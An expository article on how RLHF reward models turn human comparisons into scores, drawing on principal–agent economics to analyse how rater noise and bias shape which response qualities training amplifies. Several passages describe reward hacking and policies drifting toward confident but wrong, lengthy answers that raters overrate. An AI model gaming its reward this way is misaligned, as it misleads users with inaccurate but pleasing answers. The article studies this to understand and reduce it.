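# Measurement noise and which behaviors RLHF inflates

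## What does training on human preferences measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which responses are better. It suits goals that people recognize more easily than they can define. Most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, for example, even though few could write a formula for helpfulness. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and RLHF has since become one of several training stages. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three kinds of training that developers now use after a model has learned to predict text. They give the model sample answers to imitate, train it on human preferences, and reward it for solving problems, mostly in mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. RLHF belongs to the preference stage, which mostly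 shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

Raters can reward only what they perceive. They can see at a glance whether a response is long or uses bullet points, but checking its facts may take research. Whether this difference determines which qualities increase in training is a question about measurement, and answering it requires some background on how preference training works.

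### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest, and a model produces two answers. The plain answer correctly gives about 70 °C and attributes it to the low air pressure, all in one sentence. The confident answer wrongly gives 85 °C without hedging, and explains vapor pressure fluently in four paragraphs under bold headings. A rater who knows little physics prefers the confident answer.

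The model that wrote both answers, called the base policy, has already learned to answer questions by imitating examples. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, using a method that became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

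Developers then fit a reward model to these pairs. It is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

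Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the rater chose the confident answer but the reward model initially scores the plain answer one point higher, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 27%. The loss on that pair is about 1.3, and the update raises the confident answer's score and lowers the plain answer's. Adding ten points to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), stresses that comparisons identify only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

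A single misjudged pair has little effect on a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs, but if raters repeatedly prefer fluent wrong answers, the model learns to score such answers highly.

### From a score to a changed model

The last step shifts the policy toward responses with high reward. Developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

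averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores deserve less trust far away from them.

This objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*:

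$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the base policy gives a plain, correct answer three times as often as a confident, wrong one, and the reward model scores the confident answer one point higher. With $\beta = 2$, the odds of the confident answer rise by a factor of about 1.6, and the plain answer remains more likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, they rise by a factor of 7.4, and the confident answer becomes about two and a half times as likely as the plain one. Training by this formula only reweights responses that the base policy could already give.

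Practical training approximates the solution by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model in small steps. Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model directly from the preference pairs, but Liu and colleagues derive it from the same two formulas, so it relies on the same assumptions.

Best-of-n is simpler still, and researchers often use it in experiments because it requires no training of the policy. The base policy draws $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If one draw in ten is a confident wrong answer and the reward model scores those highest, best-of-16 returns one 81% of the time. Larger $n$ means stronger optimization. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence from the base policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and that the chosen response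 scores higher than an ordinary draw at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. For $n = 16$ these bounds are 1.84 and 94%. Earlier papers had treated the KL bound as the exact value. It is far from exact for a toy model with two equally likely outputs, whose divergence can never exceed $\log 2$. For language models, where any single response is very improbable, the true value is close to the bound, according to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024).

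### One label, many qualities

The label doesn't show whether the rater preferred the confident answer for its length, headings, tone or apparent correctness. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to combine helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness into one ranking. Raters prioritized helpfulness when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the same two answers could be ranked in the opposite order under the two sets of instructions.

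Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) warned that models trained on preferences recorded without reasons can learn accidental patterns in the data, such as favoring long but unhelpful responses. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset, they had annotators rate correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, as well as overall helpfulness.

A simple approximation makes the compression easier to handle. Near typical responses, the reward behaves roughly like a weighted sum of qualities:

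$$r(x, y) \approx c(x) + w_1 q_1(x, y) + w_2 q_2(x, y) + \dots + w_k q_k(x, y).$$

Each $q$ is one respect in which a response can be better or worse, such as accuracy or length. Each $w$ is a reward weight, which is how much the score rises when that quality increases and the others stay fixed. The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 1, the plain Everest answer rates 1 on accuracy, 0.3 on confidence and 0.1 on length, while the confident one rates 0, 0.9 and 0.8. With a weight of 1 on all three, the confident answer scores 0.3 points higher and wins 57% of comparisons, because its combined lead of 1.3 on confidence and length outweighs the plain answer's lead of 1 on accuracy.

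Researchers have fitted weights of this kind to real preferences. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) describes a method that prompts a language model to score each response on individual qualities, then combines the scores by logistic regression to predict human choices. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports coefficients for a linear model with 50 features. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons for helpful and harmless dialogue, educational content got 0.283, clear sections 0.206 and detailed explanations 0.197. On SHP, which draws on Reddit votes, a tone of surprise got 0.217 and a playful tone 0.159, so different crowds evidently reward different qualities.

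Correlations are a looser guide, because a quality can matter a great deal to people and still explain few of their choices. In a successor dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that rated helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and only 0.06 with verbosity. The correlation with coherence had been 0.63 in the earlier dataset, and they attributed the fall to stronger models, whose responses were nearly all coherent, so differences in coherence could explain little of the variation in helpfulness.

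Under the exact solution above, a small amount of optimization raises the average of quality $q_j$ by roughly $\mathrm{Cov}(q_j, r)/\beta$, with the covariance taken over the base policy's responses. Because $r$ is a weighted sum of the qualities, this equals $w_j \mathrm{Var}(q_j)/\beta$ when they vary independently. The increase then depends on the quality's weight and on how much the base policy already varies in that quality. If qualities are correlated, one with no weight at all can rise. For example, rewarding detail also increases length if more detailed responses tend to be longer.

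The approximation has limits. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming preferences are linear when they are not can distort comparisons of how much each criterion matters. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports almost no correlation between preference and either sentiment (0.017) or markers of politeness (−0.007), but argues that such weak features can still help prediction in combination. Weights also vary by topic. The method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for clusters of topics in which the labels select for or against a given trait, since they may favor it in one cluster and disfavor it in another. A reward weight is therefore best read as a local slope, valid for a certain kind of prompt and for responses fairly close to the usual ones.

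### Noise and bias

Raters can misjudge a quality in two ways. Measurement noise is random error that averages zero, as when one rater thinks an answer is slightly less accurate than it is and another thinks it is slightly more accurate. Measurement bias is error in a consistent direction, as when raters mistake confident wording for accuracy.

Suppose a plain answer has a true accuracy of 8 points and a confident answer has 3. Each rater's score for each answer includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3, so the average of ten raters has an error with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95. If every rater also adds 6 points to the confident answer because it sounds confident, the averages settle around 8 for the plain answer and 9 for the confident one, which ranks the less accurate answer higher. The table gives the chance that the raters' average produces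 this wrong ranking.

| Raters averaged | Random error only | Random error plus trust in a confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 59% |
| 10 | about 0.01% | 77% |
| 100 | practically zero | 99% |

More raters cure the noise. They make the biased result more certain.

We can write a rater's perceived accuracy as $a + b\,t + \varepsilon$, where $a$ is the true accuracy, $t$ the confidence of the tone, $b$ the strength of the bias and $\varepsilon$ the noise. If raters give perceived accuracy a weight of $w$, the reward contains $w a + w b\, t$, so a confident tone unintentionally gets a weight of $w b$. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found this bias in experiments that varied how assertive the responses were. Assertiveness skewed annotators' judgments of errors, and annotators preferred the more assertive outputs. The paper also found that overall preference scores under-represented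 factuality. Its evidence that RLHF training itself raises assertiveness is preliminary.

Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that comes from real differences in the quality being measured. If true accuracy varies across responses with a standard deviation of 3, a single rater whose random errors also have a standard deviation of 3 has a reliability of 0.5, and the average of ten such raters has a reliability of 0.91. Agreement among raters is the usual evidence of reliability, but it is imperfect. Ten people who all trust a confident tone will agree with one another even when they are wrong. People may also disagree without any error, because one wants detail and another wants brevity. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons, a figure that mixes error with taste and covers all qualities at once. The Bradley–Terry formula likewise allows for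 chance in the overall choice but does not separate errors about accuracy from errors about length.

Bias thus has an obvious route into the reward, whereas the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero and leaves no term of its own. Noise may still matter, because in the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of an agent who divides effort among several tasks, incentives should pull effort toward the tasks that the employer can measure precisely. Experiments can test whether something similar happens in RLHF, with the qualities that raters measure with less noise growing more in training. A quality is amplified if it grows more than people want, and neglected if it grows less than they want or declines.

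A more familiar explanation of what goes wrong starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. For RLHF, this means a policy optimized for the reward model's score will drift toward responses that the reward model overrates.

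## What does the Holmström–Milgrom model predict about noisy measures?

Many employees earn a fixed wage, even in jobs where the employer could count what they produce. Economists long had trouble explaining this, because their models treated a job as a single task and so predicted more performance pay than firms offer. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) instead modeled a worker with several tasks. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which are harder to measure.

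### Deriving the pay weights

The model has an employer and a worker, whom economists call the principal and the agent. The worker puts effort $e_i$ into task $i$. The employer cannot see effort, only a signal of it for each task:

$$x_i = e_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The noise $\varepsilon_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and is independent across tasks. For a teacher, $e_1$ might be effort on basic skills, $x_1$ the class's test score, and $\varepsilon_1$ the luck of which questions came up. Pay is linear in the signals:

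$$\text{pay} = s + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2.$$

The salary $s$ is fixed. The pay weight $\alpha_i$ is what the worker earns for each extra unit of signal $i$.

The model's results depend on its assumption that pay is linear. James Mirrlees had shown that an employer free to choose any pay scheme could make noise almost harmless by paying a flat wage and threatening a severe penalty for very bad results, which a diligent worker would hardly ever suffer. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes this example as extremely unrealistic. The scheme works only because the worker chooses effort once and cannot react to results as they come in. Salespeople who have met a monthly target, by contrast, may hold back sales for the next month. Linear pay removes that temptation because every sale earns the same. Holmström and Milgrom had proved in 1987 that linear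 pay is optimal for a worker who can watch results and adjust effort, given a particular form of risk aversion.

The worker dislikes both effort and risk. Under that form of risk aversion, with normal noise, uncertain pay is worth its average minus $r/2$ times its variance. Here $r$ measures risk aversion and has nothing to do with the reward in RLHF. The contract's value to the worker is therefore

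$$s + \sum_i \alpha_i e_i - C(e) - \frac{r}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i^2 \sigma_i^2,$$

where $C(e)$ is the cost of effort and the last term is the cost of bearing risk.

Suppose first that the tasks do not interfere with each other and that effort $e_i$ on task $i$ costs the worker $\frac{c}{2}e_i^2$, where $c$ sets how quickly additional effort becomes burdensome. The worker adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it pays, so $c\,e_i = \alpha_i$, or $e_i = \alpha_i / c$.

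Each unit of effort on task $i$ brings the employer a benefit of $B_i$. A worker who faces more risk will demand a higher salary, so the employer ends up paying for the risk. The salary itself only moves money from one party to the other. The best weights are therefore those that maximize the combined gain,

$$\sum_i \left[B_i e_i - \frac{c}{2}e_i^2 - \frac{r}{2}\alpha_i^2\sigma_i^2\right].$$

Substituting $e_i = \alpha_i/c$ and setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha_i$ to zero gives

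$$\alpha_i = \frac{B_i}{1 + r\,c\,\sigma_i^2}.$$

Without noise, the weight equals $B_i$, so the worker earns the full value of extra effort. The weight falls as noise, risk aversion, or $c$ increases. A higher $c$ lowers the weight because effort responds less to pay when it gets burdensome faster.

If two tasks are equally valuable and equally hard, with $B = r = c = 1$, and their noise variances are 0.25 and 4, the precisely measured task gets a weight of $1/1.25 = 0.8$ and the noisy one $1/5 = 0.2$. Effort equals the weight here, so the worker puts four times as much into the precise task. Raising the noisy task's weight to 0.8 would produce another 0.6 units of effort, but the risk on that task would then cost 1.28, more than the 0.8 that the total effort on it is worth.

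### When tasks compete for effort

Tasks usually draw on the same hours. If a worker's cost of effort depends only on the total, $e_1 + e_2$, another hour adds the same cost on either task, so the worker spends every hour on the task that pays more. The noisy task gets no effort under weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and it would also get none under weights of 0.51 and 0.49.

An employer who needs both tasks must make the weights equal. The worker then has no reason to prefer either and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Suppose that effort is worth 1 per unit when the worker splits it evenly, and nothing if the worker neglects either task. With $r = c = 1$ as before, a common weight $\alpha$ yields a combined gain of

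$$\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}(0.25 + 4),$$

which is highest at $\alpha = 1/5.25$, or about 0.19. The weight on the precise task has dropped from 0.8 to 0.19, though its signal is as precise as ever. Poor measurement of one task has weakened the incentive for the other.

Competition can also be partial. Holmström and Milgrom treat the case of teachers who teach both basic skills and higher-order thinking, when no one can measure the thinking. They assume that teachers do some of it anyway, without being paid for it. The best weight on basic skills is then

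$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

$C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ correspond to $c$ for the two tasks, and $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of higher-order teaching that each extra unit of drilling displaces. If that is half a unit, and a unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1, each extra unit of drilling brings a net benefit of 0.5. With the other values as before, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.42, and even a noiseless test would raise it only to 0.5. When the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and rewarding basic skills becomes more attractive.

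The same logic can justify paying nothing for performance. Holmström and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a contractor to renovate a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects those. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor focus only on finishing on time. A fixed fee is best, because people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and a contractor on a fixed fee is willing to divide that work as the homeowner prefers.

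An employer can therefore encourage work that is hard to measure either by paying for it, even if the signal is poor, or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. A firm with several employees can also separate the tasks. In the model, the firm should assign two identical workers jobs that differ as much as possible in how easily it can measure performance. It can then offer strong incentives to the worker with the more measurable tasks without drawing effort away from the others.

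### Noise acts through the employer

In the model, workers under a given linear contract do not avoid tasks because their measures are noisy. The worker's effort satisfies $c\,e_i = \alpha_i$, which does not include the noise variance. Additive noise raises or lowers pay by the same amount whatever the worker does, so it gives no reason to work more or less.

Suppose the weight on a task is 0.8 and the noise variance rises from 0.25 to 4 while the contract stays the same. The cost of the risk to the worker rises from 0.08 to 1.28, and the worker may quit if the salary does not rise to cover it. But a worker who stays still chooses an effort of 0.8. Effort moves toward the precisely measured task only when the employer rewrites the contract, which requires the employer to know how noisy each measure is and have a reason to care.

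The reason, in the basic model, is the worker's risk aversion. With $B = c = 1$ and the same two noise variances, the best weights for separate tasks are:

| Risk aversion $r$ | Weight on the precise task (variance 0.25) | Weight on the noisy task (variance 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

A worker who is indifferent to risk should earn the full value of their work on both tasks, however noisy the signals, because noise doesn't change their average pay and they need no compensation for the risk. In RLHF, the policy takes the worker's place, but no employer sets its reward weights by this formula. The model's prediction about noise therefore carries over only if noise changes those weights in some other way.

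Holmström and Milgrom say that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis, and their result about the contractor holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. But in that example the homeowner has no measure of courtesy or care. With an unbiased measure, even a very noisy one, the homeowner could pay such a contractor the full value of both kinds of work. So when a worker is indifferent to risk, effort is distorted by the lack of a measure but not by noise in an unbiased one. A quality that raters judge badly but without bias is closer to having a noisy measure than to having none, unless their judgments contain almost no information about it.

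Noise does affect the incentive to work harder when pay depends on a threshold. Suppose a worker earns a bonus only if the signal exceeds a target. More effort raises the chance of crossing it, by an amount that depends on the noise. For someone whose effort is exactly at the target, doubling the standard deviation of the noise halves the gain from a little more effort. More noise can strengthen the incentive for someone far below the target, because luck might now make up the difference. So the claim that noise leaves effort unchanged requires linear pay as well as additive noise.

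### Tests on human workers

The theory predicts that workers shift effort toward whatever they are paid for and that employers weaken incentives when measures are noisy. The evidence is better for the first prediction.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the model in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), at five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packaging. Their managers recorded each person's output, but inspected at most 5% of the items and did not trace defects to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors who checked every item and recorded who had made it. The managers kept these inspections secret from the workers, who did not know that an experiment was under way.

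Each of the nine sessions lasted about three days. After a baseline period, a random half of the workers received a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the other half received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Then the groups swapped. The target averaged 24% above normal output, and the bonuses were roughly 40% of base pay.

The bonus raised hourly output by about 16% compared with the letter alone. Quality fell, though output net of defects still rose. The average defect rate was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. In regressions that compare each worker with themselves, the estimated increase in defects is 72% relative to the letter, much larger than the one-third rise in the raw averages. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the regressions use the logarithm of the defect rate and a quarter of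 the hourly observations had no defects. The researchers had to add a tiny constant before taking logs, though they report that the choice of constant does not affect the results.

The bonus's effect depended heavily on base pay. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and defects by 97%. Among those who already earned a piece rate, output rose by less than 4%, and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise find a significant trade-off between quality and quantity only among workers on a flat wage.

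Earlier studies had found weaker trade-offs or none, and Hong and colleagues think this is because someone was usually watching the unrewarded work. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories had found that a bonus for quantity caused no loss of quality on tasks where managers could see the quality. Academic referees showed a similar pattern when the *Journal of Public Economics* paid them to submit reports on time. They became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their anonymous reports to authors, however, became slightly shorter. People may keep doing an unpaid task well if neglecting it could hurt their reputation, an incentive that the pay weights alone do not capture.

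The factory experiment compared quantity, which managers counted, with quality, which they barely checked, but it did not vary noise. The researchers left random error out of their version of the model because they considered it unnecessary for understanding how workers respond to a contract. The experiment therefore supports the account of how effort follows pay weights, but does not test how noise affects those weights.

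Studies of employers' choices are less favorable to the theory. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collects studies of whether people in riskier settings have weaker performance incentives, as the formula implies. Studies of executives usually examined whether those at firms with more volatile returns owned a smaller share of the company, and studies of sharecroppers examined whether those with less predictable harvests kept a smaller part of the crop. For retail chains, researchers examined whether riskier outlets were less likely to be franchised, since franchise owners keep most of what they earn, while managers of company stores are paid a salary.

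| Setting | Studies | Weaker incentives with more risk | No clear relationship | Stronger incentives with more risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 11 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecroppers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchising | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Prendergast explains the positive results by delegation, using a model without risk aversion. A construction company knows how to do business in Canada, so it can tell its project manager there what to do, check that it gets done and pay a salary. In Armenia, where it has little experience, it leaves decisions to the manager and ties pay to profit. If the returns to two possible activities vary independently around the same average with standard deviation $\sigma$, a manager who can see which is better gains about $0.56\,\sigma$ over a company that picks blindly. The greater the uncertainty, the more the company gains by letting the manager choose, and paying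 for results keeps the manager from choosing the more pleasant activity instead.

Delegation also complicates a standard conclusion about complex jobs. In a survey of the field, Prendergast (1999) wrote that such jobs should seldom have explicit performance pay, because workers have many ways to shift effort toward what earns a bonus. The later paper adds that employers also have the most trouble knowing what to ask for in complex jobs, which favors paying for results if a good overall measure exists.

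These studies mostly measure risk by how much profits or harvests vary, which differs from error in judging a worker's performance. Prendergast counts Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's research on sales agents in the electronics industry as finding no relationship between risk and franchise-like arrangements. Yet Holmström and Milgrom cite the same research in support of their theory, because the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople, typically on fixed wages, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. The theory may do better when the data concern measurement itself, although one industry is weak evidence.

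*Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* (Corgnet and Hernán-González, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the noise directly. When the link between effort and output became noisier, participants acting as employers raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory and to Corgnet and Hernán-González's expectations, workers produced substantially more in the noisy condition, even though their incentives were weaker. People evidently respond to noise in ways the model leaves out, so their behavior is an unreliable guide to how noise would affect a system that simply maximizes a score.

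### Precise measures can be distorted

Prendergast qualifies the argument about delegation. If the manager in Armenia can doctor the accounts more easily than the one in Canada, paying for profit becomes less attractive in Armenia, and the relationship between uncertainty and incentives can turn negative again. The cause is then a measure that rewards the wrong thing, which can happen without randomness.

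Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) analyzes contracts that pay for something other than what the employer wants. These contracts generally fail to produce the ideal effort even when the worker is indifferent to risk, and how badly they fail depends on how the measure relates to the employer's goal. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) separates two properties of a performance measure, its noise (risk) and its misalignment with the goal (distortion).

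The bank Wells Fargo, for example, judged branch managers by how many products they sold to existing customers, and some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Holmström treats the fake accounts as a second activity that raises the measure without helping the employer. In his simplest version, the employer values only $e_1$ but observes $x = e_1 + e_2$, with no noise.

Let the cost of effort be $\frac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2)$. A pay weight of $\alpha$ then produces equal amounts of real work and manipulation, $e_1 = e_2 = \alpha$, and the employer and worker's combined gain is $\alpha - \alpha^2$. At full incentives, $\alpha = 1$, the gain is zero because the cost of manipulation cancels out the net benefit of real work. The best weight is 0.5, which yields a gain of 0.25, half of what they could achieve if the measure tracked only real work. Noise lowers the best weight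 to $1/(2 + r\sigma^2)$, but eliminating noise cannot raise it above 0.5.

The employer might do better with a noisier measure. Suppose another signal responds only to real work, but with random error of variance $\sigma^2$. With $r = 1$, the best contract based on that signal alone yields a gain of $1/(2 + 2\sigma^2)$. At a variance of 0.25 the gain is 0.4, compared with 0.25 from the exact but distorted count, and the noisy signal is better until its variance reaches 1. Accuracy ratings that reward a confident tone are distorted in the same way as the count of accounts.

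## How could measurement noise change what a reward model rewards?

RLHF maximizes expected reward, so a response that scores 1 for certain counts the same as one that scores 0 or 2 with equal probability. The policy therefore resembles a worker who is indifferent to risk, and in the 1991 model, noise doesn't change the best pay weights for such a worker. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) derives the best contract for this kind of worker when there is no fixed salary. If doubling all effort multiplies its cost by $2^k$, the best pay weight on each task is the task's value divided by $k$. The weights are therefore proportional to the tasks' values and don't depend on noise.

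*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to RLHF. In the paper's model, the policy divides limited effort among qualities and most neglects those that the evaluation leaves out. That result does not depend on noise variance either. In one example, raters struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from incorrect but pleasing ones, and Wang and Huang conclude that the reward will overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy. That follows only if the raters' difficulty lowers the weight on accuracy relative to the weight on satisfaction, which Wang and Huang assume but do not derive.

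Developers estimate those weights from comparisons rather than setting them by formula. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is linear in its features, this estimation is a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. Noise can therefore affect the weights through the raters' choices or through the fit. Similarly, in Zuo's model, an employer who doesn't know what each task is worth and estimates it by ordinary regression on noisy signals gets the wrong answer, even though the worker isn't risk-averse.

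### Random misperception shrinks every weight

Suppose raters misperceive qualities at random and take their impressions at face value. Let $\Delta_j$ be the true difference between two responses in quality $j$. The rater perceives $\Delta_j + \nu_j$, where the error $\nu_j$ averages zero, has variance $\tau_j^2$ and is independent of the qualities and of the other errors. The rater then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the perceived differences. Averaged over the errors, the probability of preferring the first response is

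$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j(\Delta_j + \nu_j)\Big)\Big] \approx \sigma\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j \Delta_j}{\sqrt{1 + c^2 \sum_j w_j^2 \tau_j^2}}\right), \qquad c \approx 0.59.$$

The approximation replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve of nearly the same shape, whose average over normal errors can be calculated exactly. Every weight is then divided by the same number. If accuracy and length both have a weight of 1, raters judge length without error, and the error in the accuracy difference has a variance of 4, then the divisor is 1.54 and both weights fall to 0.65.

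When raters make errors about accuracy, the reward for length shrinks as much as the reward for accuracy. These errors make raters' choices less predictable from any feature, including length. The size of the score differences in a Bradley–Terry model depends on how predictable choices are, so all the differences shrink together.

Biostatisticians know this effect from clinical trials. Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derived a formula for the estimated treatment effect when an analysis omits patient characteristics that affect the outcome. A rater's misperception works like an omitted characteristic, since it influences the choice but nobody records it. In one of their simulations, with two million simulated patients, the true effect was 0.5, but omitting two strong characteristics reduced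 the estimate to 0.206, close to the formula's 0.220. In the social network simulations in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), omitting a characteristic unrelated to the others also shrank the remaining structural coefficients, all by roughly the same proportion.

The shrinkage varies somewhat with how likely each outcome is. In a milder set of Matthews and Badi's simulations, an effect of 0.5 fell to 0.43 when the two outcomes were about equally likely, but only to 0.49 when one was very likely. In a reward model, effects would therefore shrink less for lopsided comparisons than for close ones.

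Dividing the reward by 1.54 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the KL coefficient $\beta$ by 1.54. Training moves the policy in the same direction, but less far. Best-of-n doesn't change, because the same response still scores highest. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues more generally that for such uses a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Developers who choose $\beta$ by trial and error would probably undo much of the shrinkage without noticing.

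This result differs from the multitask model's prediction for separate tasks, where noise in one measure lowers only that task's weight. It also holds when the qualities are correlated, as long as the reward model can measure each of them and the errors are independent of all the qualities.

Measurement errors that consistently lean in one direction change what a reward model rewards. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks tolerate a lot of random label error but learn systematic error. If a bias moves the probability of a preference from 50% to 53%, the fitted reward gap shifts by 0.12 points.

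The amount of noise may also depend on the response. If facts are harder to check in long answers, raters' choices between long answers will be less predictable, and a mistake will lower the reward for a long answer less than for a short one. This happens even though each misjudgment is random.

### Raters who discount what they see poorly

Raters who know that they are bad at judging accuracy might not take their impressions at face value. Suppose accuracy $a$ varies across responses with variance 1, and the rater's impression is $s = a + \varepsilon$, where the noise has variance $v$. If the rater has nothing else to go on, the best estimate of how far a response's accuracy lies from the average is

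$$\hat a = \frac{s}{1+v},$$

which is the impression multiplied by its reliability. A rater who values accuracy at $B$ will then give it a weight of $B/(1+v)$, while a quality the rater sees exactly keeps its full weight.

This has the same form as Holmström and Milgrom's pay weight, $B/(1 + rc\sigma^2)$. With $B = 1$, noise variances of 0.25 and 4 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the earlier example of two separate tasks. Although no one in this version is averse to risk, the weight falls with noise because a noisy impression carries little information about the response, and a sensible rater won't let it outweigh something easy to see. Whether the multitask prediction carries over to RLHF therefore depends heavily on whether raters discount noisy impressions.

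Raters usually do have something else to go on. Let $t$ be the confidence of the tone, also with variance 1, and let it correlate with accuracy at $\rho$. The rater perceives $t$ exactly and cares only about accuracy. The best linear estimate, $\hat a = w_s s + w_t t$, has an error uncorrelated with both $s$ and $t$, which requires

$$(1+v)\,w_s + \rho\, w_t = 1, \qquad \rho\, w_s + w_t = \rho.$$

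Solving the two equations gives

$$w_s = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+v-\rho^2}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\rho v}{1+v-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the weights are 0.43 on accuracy and 0.29 on confidence. The rater's true weights are 1 and 0, so a cue that the rater considers worthless in itself earns a reward. The cue's weight increases with the noise:

| Noise variance | Reliability of the impression | Weight on accuracy | Weight on confidence |
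|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

A rater judging alone is right to discount a noisy impression and lean partly on confidence. But when a reward model learns from thousands of such judgments, the raters' random errors largely cancel out, while the 0.29 weight on confidence remains because they all relied on the same cue. Discounting has therefore turned measurement noise into a bias toward confidence. If ten raters pooled their raw impressions first and discounted afterward, the noise variance would be 0.1 and the weight on confidence only 0.06.

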